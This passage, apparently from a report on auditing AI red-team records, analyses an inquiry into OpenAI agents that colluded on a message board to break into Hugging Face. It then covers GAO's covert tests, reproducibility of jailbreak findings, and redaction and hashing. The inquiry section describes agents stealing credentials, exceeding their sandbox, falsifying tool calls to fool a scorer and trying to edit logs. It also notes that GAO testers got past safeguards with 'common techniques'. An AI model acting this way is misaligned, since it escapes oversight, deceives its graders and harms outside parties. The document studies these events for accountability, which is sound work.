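Agents sometimes learned the time while they were working, for instance by running a command that prints the date. The investigators used these moments as fixed points and spaced the steps between them evenly. If step *i* happened at time *tᵢ* and step *j* at time *tⱼ*, the estimate for a step *k* between them is

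*tᵢ* + (*tⱼ* − *tᵢ*) × (*k* − *i*) / (*j* − *i*).

If step 100 happened at 14:00 and step 140 at 14:20, linear interpolation puts step 110 at 14:05, because it assumes that all steps take the same time. If one of the first few steps was a download that took 15 minutes, and the others took about eight seconds each, step 110 happened at about 14:16.

The investigators tested the method about 139,000 times by hiding a known time and estimating it from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, though the worst was about nine hours off. This test overstates the method's accuracy because known times tend to cluster, and the test mostly covered those clusters. The investigators therefore asked OpenAI for 20 exact times, ten of them for actions between fixed points. Their estimates for those ten were within a few minutes of the exact times.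 METR still warns that some estimated times could be off by hours, especially near the start or end of a transcript.

OpenAI's report provides another check, since the investigators published without seeing it. The investigators put the discovery of working Hugging Face credentials at around 9:40 on 10 July (OpenAI gives 9:41), the first leak from Hugging Face's servers at around 4:40 the next morning (4:38), and the first successful attempt to run code there at around 16:00 (16:07). The times match closely, but METR had taken some technical details of the attack from OpenAI's and Hugging Face's timelines, so the two accounts are not fully independent. They also differ on how many working credentials the agent found at 9:41, with METR reporting two and OpenAI 14.

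Times like these can establish that one stage of the attack followed another by several hours, but not always which agent did something first. METR credits one agent with the first falsified tool call that others widely discussed, but at least three agents appear to have falsified one slightly earlier. METR gives inaccurate times as one possible explanation. One apparent case is dated before the message board existed, which METR believes is a mistake.

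### Entries that the agents falsified

At least 96 of the transcripts, just over 7%, contain tool calls that agents falsified, so the commands or results shown differ from what happened. The agents expected an automatic scorer to read their transcripts and reject any solution they reached by cheating, but OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

All the cases the investigators found were small experiments and easy to recognise. But the count of 96 is a minimum, because the search missed at least one known case and a skilful falsification would look like an ordinary tool call. METR looked for subtler cases and found none. It argues that the agents would have had to improve a lot to get from these crude experiments to tampering that erases its own traces, so some attempts in between should have turned up. This is reasonable, particularly as the agents tended to announce their progress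 to one another. However, each improvement would also have made the tampering harder to spot, and METR admits that it did not search the message board thoroughly for announcements of success.

OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". That is hard to reconcile with 96 transcripts containing false entries. OpenAI may mean only that no agent rewrote entries already in the log, and the investigators agree that they saw no agent succeed in doing so. Redwood Research explains that agents did change some logs they could access, but that the transcripts did not come from those logs. Cryptographic signatures can show that nobody has altered a record since it was signed, but they cannot show that its entries were true.

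The false entries barely weaken the finding that the agents misbehaved. An agent trying to deceive a scorer would make cheating look like honest work, so a transcript that shows an agent attacking Hugging Face is more trustworthy than one that shows it only doing its task. The agents' written reasoning offers a further check. A search found no agents that had doctored it to fool the scorer, apparently because they did not expect the scorer to read it.

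### The copy of the message board

OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended. The copy contained about 1.2 million entries in the agents' usual format. Most were fragments of files, and together the entries made up more than 70,000 messages and files.

Agents had the means to change the record before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. On 13 July, according to OpenAI, they obtained a key that let them create administrator credentials for the server. On 19 July, agents running a different model found material left over from the earlier break-in and used it to regain administrator access.

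METR considers it unlikely that agents changed the board in any way that matters. In its transcripts, some agents tried to edit or delete messages, but none succeeded, and agents had little reason to do so. But METR had no transcripts from 19 July, when deleting messages would have been relatively easy, so it does not rule out such changes.

Many messages also survive in the transcripts of the agents that wrote or read them, and deleting a message from the board would not remove those copies. An investigator could therefore look for messages that appear in the transcripts but not on the board. The results would be hard to interpret, because agents often tried to post messages and failed, for example when the text was too long. METR compiled a list of about 110,000 messages from the transcripts, far more than the board held, and attributes much of the excess to failed posts.

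The board also provided no way to check who had written a message. One agent admitted accidentally impersonating another. Nineteen agents then began signing some of their messages cryptographically, but had signed only 429 by the end of 13 July. For a while the investigators were not sure that a name always referred to the same agent. They became more confident once they could use the wider set of transcripts to trace almost any message to its writer.

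### AI analysts

Most transcripts were extremely long, often many millions of tokens, so three people could not read them in six days. The investigators gave most of the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in credits from OpenAI. These agents searched every transcript for a dozen kinds of behaviour, selected passages for the investigators to read, and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis.

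The machine-generated analyses contained mistakes that a competent person with enough time would probably have avoided. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, which the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten hits, of which only three to six were genuine. The investigators also had to merge two categories of message because the classifier could not reliably tell them apart.

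A slant in the summaries is harder to deal with than scattered mistakes, because more analysis by the same model will repeat it. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent in the transcript. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository, with a description that made it sound harmless. The AI analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators had another AI analyst review the episode, and it suggested that the first had, if anything, overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the submission.

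METR therefore suspects that the summaries are too charitable about the agents' motives and may exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack and made up about 5% of the agents. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but are not confident that they would have caught any. Using another company's model would have reduced this conflict of interest, but that model might have had its own bias. People also make errors when they summarise. Axios wrote that thousands of agents had collaborated on the message board, while METR counted roughly 1,200 in the period it studied.

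How much this weakens a finding depends on how the investigators used the analysis. If an AI analyst pointed to a passage and a person then read it in context, the finding rests on the passage, so it hardly matters that an AI found it. But the investigators could not check many of the anecdotes this way, and the accuracy of a count depends on the classifier that produced it.

A search that finds nothing, like a run of clean attempts, is weaker evidence against rare behaviour than against common behaviour. Suppose a classifier has a 70% chance of catching each real case, independently of the others. It would miss a single case 30% of the time, but it would miss all of ten cases only about six times in a million. Missing all ten is much more likely if the misses have a common cause, such as the classifier's tendency to accept the agents' own explanations.

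### Which conclusions hold

| Conclusion | Main evidence | How well it holds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents that should have been isolated worked together to attack Hugging Face | Transcripts, message board, records at both companies | Firmly |
| About 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack | Searches and AI classification of nearly complete data | As rough figures |
| Agents falsified some of their own tool calls | Visible mismatches in at least 96 transcripts | Firmly, though the true number may be higher |
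| They mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked | AI classification of 100 agents' reasoning | Doubtful |
| Impossible tasks led them to cheat | A strong association, with no experiment | Plausible |
| They rarely tried to deceive humans | AI searches that found few cases | Weakly |
| They never deleted messages or rewrote earlier entries | No successful attempt seen | Unproven |

It is beyond reasonable doubt that the agents attacked Hugging Face, because Hugging Face has its own records. Dubach cites a timeline from Hugging Face based on about 17,600 recovered agent actions. OpenAI also reports that Hugging Face, in its own response to the break-in, had already replaced some of the credentials that OpenAI found among its agents' files. The agents had also gained access to parts of Hugging Face's systems, so they may have been able to alter some of those records, but they had no obvious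 reason to forge evidence against themselves.

Their motive is much less certain. METR writes that the attack seemed to be mainly about understanding the scorer rather than stealing answers. This relies heavily on an AI analyst's labels for 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The analyst tagged 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' attempts, so most received both tags. It then labelled the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or other attempts as the main motive for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to inspect these labels closely, and they say the two motives were often hard to separate. OpenAI describes the same attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. METR's account may be right, but the labels have not been checked closely enough to settle the disagreement.

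Testing whether impossible tasks caused the cheating would require giving the same model only solvable tasks and seeing whether it still cheated. The investigators could not do this because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model behind about 95% of the agents, and even its own researchers had no access. The association is strong. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as any other to come up. But agents may spend longer on hard tasks, and OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they could work. Without an experiment, nobody can say how much of the effect came from the impossible tasks and how much from the extra time.

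The figures also don't show how likely an agent is to take part in such an attack. Of 533 agents that were already active on the board, over 90% joined in, but OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the exact number is not public. The 700 attackers would be 3.5% of 20,000 agents or 0.9% of 80,000.

### Critics and the investigators' reply

Critics objected that OpenAI had too much control over the inquiry. The company set the dates, supplied all the data and could redact anything that was not already public. The inquiry was limited to seven agreed questions, which excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. Some critics concluded that nobody should call the report independent, since the investigators need OpenAI's goodwill to be invited back. METR concedes part of this point,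 writing that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

Neither report can prove that the transcripts are complete, or that the commands in them are the ones that ran. Signed and chained records made outside the agents' reach would have helped. Instead, the investigators had to rely partly on OpenAI's assurance that it had not redacted the transcripts.

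The investigators' main reply is that they disclosed these gaps and that their objections led OpenAI to supply more data. In their first draft, on 1 August, they said that they could not draw confident conclusions because they did not know how complete the data was. Two days later they proposed a much broader dataset. OpenAI said that this would take substantially longer to assemble, so it went ahead with the existing data and let them describe its limits. In their next draft, on 7 August, they warned that the transcripts covered only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI confirmed this with its larger sample, and by 15 August it had supplied the broader dataset.

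For the week from 7 to 13 July, this test is good evidence against the charge that OpenAI selectively withheld transcripts. If OpenAI had held back the transcripts of agents that wrote a tenth of the messages, about ten of the 100 sampled messages should have had no identifiable writer, but only one did. To hide those agents from the test, OpenAI would also have had to remove their messages from the board. The test does not prove that every transcript is there, but few of the main findings need such proof. METR does not claim that no agent ever erased its own history, which would require something close to proof that the transcripts are complete.

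Better data from one week doesn't answer the objection about scope, because it can't show what happened in the other weeks. OpenAI's report traces the agents' message boards back to May, but the investigators saw only one transcript from before 6 July. OpenAI told them its switch to a new server on that date had erased the earlier messages. In its report, OpenAI says it preserved the old server's storage, so copies may still exist.

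## Records that exist but are withheld

Whoever holds a withheld record can still check findings against it. If OpenAI still has the earlier message boards, it can read them and could let others do so. The original runs of the benchmark that Shaw audited stored only percentages, so nobody can now examine those runs in more detail.

Suppose the bakery's team publishes 50 of its 200 transcripts, including all six in which the assistant leaks the flavour, and keeps the other 150 private. The team knows the success rate is 3%. A reader who takes nothing on trust has to treat the 150 as missing attempts, so the rate could be anywhere from 3% (6 in 200) to 78% (156 in 200). The reader can't be sure the 150 transcripts exist, since a team that had deleted them could also say it was unable to share them.

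### The GAO tests

In November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, released a report but withheld most of the evidence behind it. *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) describes tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, which GAO had identified as the four most used AI platforms as of April 2026. Investigators randomly assigned two platforms to a scenario about building a bomb and two to a scenario about attacking the electrical grid. They tested each platform once, in spring 2026, without telling the companies.

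All four platforms produced plans that GAO considered feasible, each in less than 12 hours. Every platform's safeguards reacted by refusing, removing information or suspending the account, but the investigators got around them with common techniques. GAO ran these tests and also judged the resulting plans, using research, surveillance and interviews with experts. One expert was a bomb squad commander, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). Mascaro's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that the checks also found mistakes, such as roads in the wrong place in one plan.

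GAO's 61-page report summarises each test and includes the companies' responses. A table shows whether each plan included a method, a location and a time. GAO withheld the prompts, the technical instructions and the name of the platform behind each result, using the labels Platform A to Platform D instead. It assigned the letters at random, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). ABC News reports that GAO shared its findings with the companies on request.

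All four companies said they had improved their products since the tests. Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models. Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester could get harmful content by lying about the purpose of a request, but wrote that it could not verify GAO's findings.

### What the tests support

GAO's best-supported claim is that a skilled tester could get each platform to produce a plan that experts took seriously. Outsiders can't read the transcripts, so they have to take GAO's word for this. But the companies may have logs of the conversations, which would make it risky for GAO to invent or exaggerate them. GAO also concludes that if its investigators had been malicious and had carried out the plans, "we could have caused grave harm". That conclusion depends on GAO's checks of whether the plans would work, because the transcripts alone could not show this.

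GAO itself described its sample as not statistically significant, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *GAO's Chatbots Produced Attack Plans. The Coverage Split Over the Word "Failed"* (2026), a machine-written comparison of news coverage. One success in one test is very weak evidence of how often a platform complies, since a platform that complied only 5% of the time would still have a 5% chance of producing that result.

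If the four tests were independent, the chance that all four would succeed is the product of the four platforms' success rates. For a given average, that product is largest when the rates are equal. With an average of 47%, it is at most 0.47⁴, or about 5%, so the average was probably higher. But this average applies to investigators who knew how to get around safeguards and kept trying for hours. It doesn't measure how often an ordinary user, or even an ordinary criminal, would succeed.

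FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that GAO discussed more than 300 prompts with one of the companies. The company counted a third of the responses as benign answers, a third as refusals and a third as redirections towards something less harmful. That leaves no share for the harmful answers GAO obtained. The thirds may have been approximate, or the company may have counted as benign some answers that became dangerous only in combination, and someone with the transcripts could check which explanation is right.

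The tests can't show which platform is the most dangerous. One grid plan gave no time for the attack and the other gave only a season, while both bomb plans gave an exact date and time. The difference could reflect the scenario, the platform or chance, and one test per platform is too few to tell which. Publishing the platforms' names would have invited a ranking that the tests couldn't support, and FedScoop reports that Anthropic objected to comparing the models. But without the names, an outsider can't match a company's claim that it has fixed a problem to the test result that revealed it.

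Whether the safeguards failed depends on what "failed" means. GAO wrote that they reacted and that its investigators circumvented them. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of technology and cybersecurity, said that in this case they "didn't work". Both descriptions are accurate, because a safeguard can refuse many requests and still let the information out eventually. Walsh went too far when he said that working out the cause behind a question is "currently beyond this technology". Four successful deceptions show that the models can misjudge a user's purpose, but not that they can never recognise it.

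The transcripts would also show which safeguards failed. Anthropic told GAO that it layers its protections because it assumes any single one can be defeated. A tester who persuaded a model to comply in one long chat got past fewer layers than one who had to open a new account after each suspension, and the two cases need different fixes.

The claim that AI adds to the danger has the weakest support. GAO acknowledges that the information was not new but writes that the platforms assembled it into plans within hours, "rather than weeks or months". This causal claim is plausible, but testing it would require similar people to attempt the same task with only a search engine and a library. GAO's summary gives a measured time for the platforms but none for people working without them.

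Some public statements and news reports left out GAO's qualifications or misdescribed its tests. Senator Maggie Hassan, who had requested the study, said that a terrorist could "in less than 12 hours walk away with a concrete playbook", although GAO had cautioned that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. She also said that an AI-planned attack was a question of when, not if, unless Congress acts, but four tests can't support that forecast. The headline of CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* adds that the platforms did so "when asked to", although they had at first refused. The opening of the ABC News article reads as if all four platforms had planned bombings, and FedScoop describes both grid plans as drone attacks, although one involved firearms. ABC News and FedScoop did report that GAO had tested each platform only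 once.

### Reasons for withholding

GAO withheld details so that nobody could reuse them, which is a strong reason to withhold prompts and instructions. Publishing them could also endanger systems that weren't tested. NIST found that attacks that worked on the more robust models in a red-teaming competition were particularly likely to work on weaker ones too. Even if a company fixes its own model before the prompts are published, it can't fix other developers' models, and nobody can recall an open model that people have already downloaded.

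Privacy is a good reason to withhold a record when a test has exposed someone who never agreed to take part. If the bakery's assistant reveals that a customer lives at 14 Mill Lane, publishing the transcript would reveal the address to many more people. Testers may also need protection, because their job is to write things they would not want a future employer to find under their names. Replacing a name or an address with a label usually solves the problem, as long as the team keeps the original.

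Companies have the strongest trade-secret argument for withholding the configuration. A system prompt or a list of filter rules may have taken months to develop, and publishing it can help competitors copy the product and attackers get around its defences. Companies would also be less willing to let outsiders test unreleased models if everything the testers saw became public. But companies can use the same argument to withhold nearly anything, including results that are merely embarrassing, and outsiders can't tell whether a withheld record really contains a trade secret.

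A transcript that helps an engineer fix a flaw can later help a plaintiff prove that the company knew about it. A company that fears such a lawsuit may test less or write less down. The records may therefore exist only if the company can keep them confidential.

### Lawyers' advice on privilege

In the United States, companies can try to protect red-team records through attorney-client privilege, which lets them withhold confidential communications made for legal advice from the other side in a legal dispute. According to Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke in *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, most courts ask whether the main purpose of a communication was legal or commercial, so copying a lawyer into routine work does not protect it. The three lawyers thought privilege would probably cover testing done at a lawyer's direction to assess compliance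 with the law, but no court had ruled on the question when they wrote.

One recommendation is to separate legal testing from ordinary testing, ideally with different teams. It follows the example of the retailer Target, which ran two investigations after a data breach, one for business purposes and one for its lawyers. A court accepted that the lawyers' investigation was privileged. A red team that does this will have two archives, and an outsider who sees the ordinary one may not know that the legal one exists.

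Eichen and colleagues also consider it safest to disclose nothing to regulators or the public, or as little as possible and only in general terms, because sharing even a summary may lose a company protection for the findings behind it. They also want companies to share the records internally with as few people as possible, which could make it harder for the engineers who need to fix the flaw to get those records.

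Privilege doesn't protect the underlying facts, so opposing lawyers can still question employees about what the tests revealed, even if the employees learned it from a privileged report. But employees' memories are less reliable than records. A witness may well remember that the bakery's assistant gave away the flavour, but probably not whether it did so in six attempts or sixteen. Courts are also more likely to lift the protection when a company reveals only the favourable parts, though this helps only if somebody sues.

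*Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a copyright case in California, raised a similar question about the plaintiffs' tests of ChatGPT. Several authors accused OpenAI of training its models on their books, and their complaint included ChatGPT's summaries of those books. OpenAI asked for the rest of their testing, including prompts whose results did not support the claim, and a magistrate judge ordered the authors to hand it over. In August 2024, District Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín overturned that order. She ruled that the prompts reflected the thinking of the authors' lawyers and were therefore opinion work product, which is strongly protected material that lawyers prepare for litigation. The authors had to disclose the prompts and account settings behind the examples in their complaint, but not the unsuccessful tests.

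The examples in the complaint show that ChatGPT can summarise a book, but not how reliably. Withholding the records did limited damage in this case because OpenAI could run as many prompts as it liked on its own models. The public is in a worse position when a developer withholds its own tests, particularly if the model is unreleased or has since changed. The ruling does not settle whether a developer could protect such tests in the same way.

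### An unpublished government report

Officials can also withhold a report without giving a public reason. WIRED reported in August 2025 that NIST had not published the results of a red-teaming exercise held at a security conference in Virginia in October 2024. Over two days, participants found 139 new ways to make AI systems misbehave. The exercise also tested NIST's framework for managing AI risks, and some participants found parts of it too vague to use.

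Sources told WIRED that the report was one of several AI documents held back to avoid a clash with the incoming Trump administration. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* describes two theories about the motive. One anonymous participant suspected political resistance to work on diversity and inclusion, while the other theory is that the government had turned its attention to weapons of mass destruction. Neither is proven, and the administration's own AI action plan called for this kind of testing.

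The figure of 139 supports the claim that the systems had many weaknesses, if the team counted distinct ones, but it can't be used to calculate a success rate without the number of attempts. Unlike Shaw's missing transcripts, the report could still be published, but it becomes less useful as companies replace the systems it covers. Delaying it can therefore cause much of the same harm as deleting it, at least for anyone who had to decide whether to use those systems.

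### Between secrecy and publication

A team that can't publish its transcripts can show them to a reviewer it trusts. Suppose a reviewer picks 30 of the bakery's 150 private transcripts at random and finds no leaks. If 13 of the 150 contained leaks, a sample of 30 would miss them all less than 5% of the time. The reviewer can therefore be 95% confident that at most 12 contain leaks. This lowers the upper limit on the overall leak rate from 78% to 9%, while the lower limit stays at 3%.

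This works only if the reviewer chooses the sample, since a bakery that chose it could easily find 30 clean transcripts. The public also has to trust the reviewer, who may depend on the company for access or fees. Reviewers can help by publishing the terms they worked under, as METR's investigators did when they disclosed that OpenAI could redact anything not already public.

Another option is to share records with a government body. NIST reports that its AI centre, CAISI, will receive data from a competition run with Gray Swan, including the participants' attack strategies. CAISI can then study attacks that would be dangerous to publish. But a public body may also withhold its conclusions, as the unpublished report shows.

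For each platform, GAO could safely publish the number of prompts, refusals, suspended accounts and abandoned conversations, along with the hours spent. These figures would show how much resistance the investigators met without revealing how to overcome it. An attacker might learn from them how long to persist, but GAO has already published the 12-hour limit. Readers still couldn't check whether GAO had classified the responses correctly, so the figures would be most useful if a reviewer had seen a sample of the transcripts behind them.

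In a redaction statement, a team explains what it has removed, why, who decided, and who may see the original. The statement is most useful when the team also marks the gaps in the text. If a bakery deletes every message containing the word "quince" to keep a new flavour secret, a reader may see a customer thanking the assistant for no apparent reason. With a marker such as "[flavour removed until launch]", the reader knows roughly what was removed and when to ask for it. A reviewer also has to check that the statement describes the removed material accurately.

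Teams can also publish a fingerprint of a file they are keeping private. The fingerprint is a short string of characters that a program called a hash function computes from the file. Changing a single letter of the file produces a different string, and with a secure function, nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same one. When the team later releases the file, anyone can run the function on it, and a matching fingerprint shows that the file hasn't changed since the team published the fingerprint.

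A fingerprint can reveal a short secret. If the bakery fingerprints a file containing only the word "quince", a competitor can run the function on every fruit in the dictionary until one matches. The bakery can prevent this by adding a long random string to the file before fingerprinting it and keeping that string private until the launch.

Fingerprinting each transcript separately also helps. The bakery can then release one transcript while keeping the others private, and if it publishes 200 fingerprints, it can't later claim to have made only 194 attempts. But the fingerprints don't show that there were only 200 attempts, or that the transcripts were accurate when the team saved them. The bakery could also delete the files. The fingerprints would still show that it once had 200, but nobody could find out what was in them.

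## Repeating a test from its records

A developer who receives the bakery's transcripts can rescore the stored replies, resend the same messages to the same assistant, or write new messages to see whether they also draw out the secret. People call all three "reproducing" a finding, but they require different records and test different things.

| Check | Records it needs | What it can show |
| --- | --- | --- |
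| Re-scoring the stored outputs | Full replies, the judge's rule and its decisions | Whether the judge was right |
| Re-running the same inputs on the same system | Exact inputs in order, the configuration, a count of attempts and successes, and access to the same model version | Whether the behaviour recurs, and how often |
| Testing the same claim with new inputs | A precise claim, the testers' instructions and access, and the rule for success | Whether the weakness extends beyond the original wording |

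Re-scoring is the easiest check, and the tested system's randomness can't affect it because the replies are fixed. It can overturn a finding. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) report that attacks written in languages with little training data had an average success rate of 96.0% under keyword matching and 2.7% under a stricter model judge. A reader who has the replies can check which figure to believe. But re-scoring can't repair a test whose inputs never arrived, as Shaw's audit showed.

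A single message is easy to re-run, but in a longer chat, the tester's second message answered the assistant's first reply and may make no sense if the assistant replies differently this time. The developer can supply the recorded conversation as history and generate only the last reply, but this tests only the last step of the attack. Having a tester adapt to the new replies is closer to what an attacker would do, but it changes the inputs. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 30 published attacks. The success rates were on average within 0.3 percentage points of the published ones, although individual attacks came out up to 16 points lower or 20 points higher.

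New inputs can reveal a weakness that old ones miss, as in the US government's hijacking tests of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest old attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%, according to CAISI's *Technical Blog*. The testers developed the new attacks on some tasks and measured them on others, so the 81% doesn't just reflect attacks tailored to particular tasks. A success with new inputs supports a general claim even if the original transcripts are lost, but it can't show that the original attempt happened. A failure may only mean that the second tester had less skill or time.

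### Randomness in the model

A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, at four temperatures. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received different verdicts (refusal, partial compliance or full compliance) on different runs.

For 89% of the copyright requests, fewer than 16 of the 20 runs agreed on a verdict, while none of the 15 self-harm requests was that unstable. A single re-run is therefore much less likely to reproduce a finding about copied song lyrics than one about a subject on which the model behaves consistently.

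Even at temperature 0, the verdict changed for between 5% and 12% of Larsen's requests. At that setting, the model always picks the most likely token, so the same input should give the same output. The judge caused some of the changes, including at least 9 of the 81 for one model.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows where much of the remaining variation comes from. Its researchers asked a large open model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 said that he was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City".

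The cause is rounding. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the result. On a typical machine, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply depends on that choice. The bakery's assistant might therefore keep its secret when the server is quiet and reveal it when the server is busy.

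Recording the seed, the number that starts the random number generator, doesn't solve this, because a seed controls the random choice of tokens but not the rounding (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026). Hardware also affects results. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. One model's accuracy on a mathematics contest varied between set-ups with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. This variation disappeared with more precise arithmetic.

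Small differences between runs can grow more when the test involves an agent, because each step feeds into the next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 attempts by agents to repair software, running the full test ten times for each configuration. The best and worst runs of the same configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and only 15.5% in all five. The study tested software repair rather than attacks, but attacks on agents go through the same kind of loop, so a developer shouldn't conclude from one run that a patch lowered the attack success rate by two points.

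A developer who lowers the temperature to 0 to make a re-run less random may get a different success rate, because changing the temperature changes the configuration being tested. In the same experiments, one agent solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0.

People who run a model themselves can repeat a test exactly. When Thinking Machines Lab fixed the order of the additions, all 1,000 answers were identical, though the fix slowed a separate speed test from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for its version, which can also repeat runs at higher temperatures if the user has set a seed. Such fixes generally work only on one type of chip, and *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes work to extend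 them to others. An exact repeat is excellent evidence that a transcript is authentic, but it can't show how often the behaviour occurs because it repeats a single draw.

### Changes in the system

Most red teams reach a commercial model through an endpoint, an online address that accepts requests. The endpoint can keep working normally while the company changes the model, software or hardware behind it, as Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*.

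Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints for *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. Every hour, they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the possible next tokens. Over more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, an average of 0.86 per endpoint per year. If changes came at that rate everywhere, a test re-run three months later would have about a 19% chance of reaching a changed system.

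Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open models, which users might expect to stay the same. The researchers found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, but with only 6.9 years of combined monitoring, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.4 changes per endpoint per year. Nobody outside the companies knows how many of the suspected changes were real, and two companies declined to give details when the researchers asked. The method also ignored small shifts, so it may have missed some changes.

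*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), a later study that used a different method, found lasting changes on 8 of 53 endpoints within 23 days. One change matched a public notice from the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different, larger model. Anyone who re-ran an old attack under the old model name would have received fluent answers from the wrong model. Sometimes a model is withdrawn without a substitute, as with the research model that OpenAI had deactivated before the Hugging Face inquiry.

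Reporting a flaw can make the finding impossible to repeat. After researchers published a set of GCG attacks, the attacks' success rate on GPT models fell to about 5% by June 2024, "likely due to safety patches", according to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025).

In November 2025, the security company SquareX reported that a hidden function in Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, could let an attacker run commands on a user's computer. In SecurityWeek's *SquareX and Perplexity Quarrel Over Alleged Comet Browser Vulnerability*, Perplexity called this "fake security research", but it also blocked the attack as a precaution. According to Help Net Security's *Security gap in Perplexity’s Comet browser exposed users to system-level attacks*, SquareX said that Perplexity did this through a silent update, and that outsiders had repeated the attack before then. A failed re-run on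 the updated browser wouldn't show whether the research was fake. Even a successful re-run on the old version wouldn't settle the whole dispute, because Perplexity also objected that a person had installed the malicious extension by hand in the demonstration.

When a repeated test gives a different result, chance and a change in the system are sometimes both plausible explanations. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* reports that Reuters reporters got sexualised images from the chatbot Grok for 45 of 55 prompts (82%) in mid-January 2026 and for 29 of 43 (67%) in a second batch later that month. Reuters couldn't tell whether the model, the company's policy or chance had caused the drop. If the prompts in both batches were equally likely to work, a gap that large would arise by chance roughly one time in ten. The batches weren't the same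 size, so the prompts can't all have matched, and differences in the prompts could also explain the drop.

### How many re-runs are enough

The formula for clean attempts, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, also gives the chance that *n* re-runs will all miss a real behaviour. If the behaviour occurs in 2% of runs, a developer who repeats the test 20 times will probably not see it, because the chance of missing it every time is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%.

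For a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, *n* must be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*). When *p* is 2%, this gives 148.3, so the developer needs 149 runs.

| True rate per run | Chance of missing it in 20 runs | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | About one in a million | 5 |
| 10% | 12% | 29 |
| 2% | 67% | 149 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 2,995 |

Suppose the developer initially thinks the behaviour is equally likely to occur in 2% of runs or never. After 20 clean runs, the probability of the 2% rate falls only from 50% to 40%. After 149 clean runs, it falls to just under 5%.

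Some developers set a minimum success rate for the attacks reported to them. To qualify for OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty programme, an attack that hijacks an agent through planted text must work at least 50% of the time (OpenAI, 2026). This sensibly limits how many reports staff must check, but it would exclude an attack that works 2% of the time, however well a team had documented it. If 100,000 agents each read the planted text once, such an attack would hijack about 2,000 of them.

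### From "not reproduced" to "false"

A developer may argue that a finding is false because nobody could reproduce it. This argument assumes that the test was repeated faithfully, and enough times that the behaviour would be expected to reappear if the finding were true. Checking either assumption requires records.

| Premise | Gap that removes it |
| --- | --- |
| The developer sent the same inputs | The archive has missing, shortened or paraphrased messages |
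| They went to the same system | The archive lacks the configuration or date, or the old version is gone |
| Both sides used the same test of success | The archive lacks the judge's rule or the full replies |
| The developer made enough runs for the claimed rate | The team kept no count of its failed attempts |
| The re-run worked | The developer's own logs don't show that the inputs arrived |

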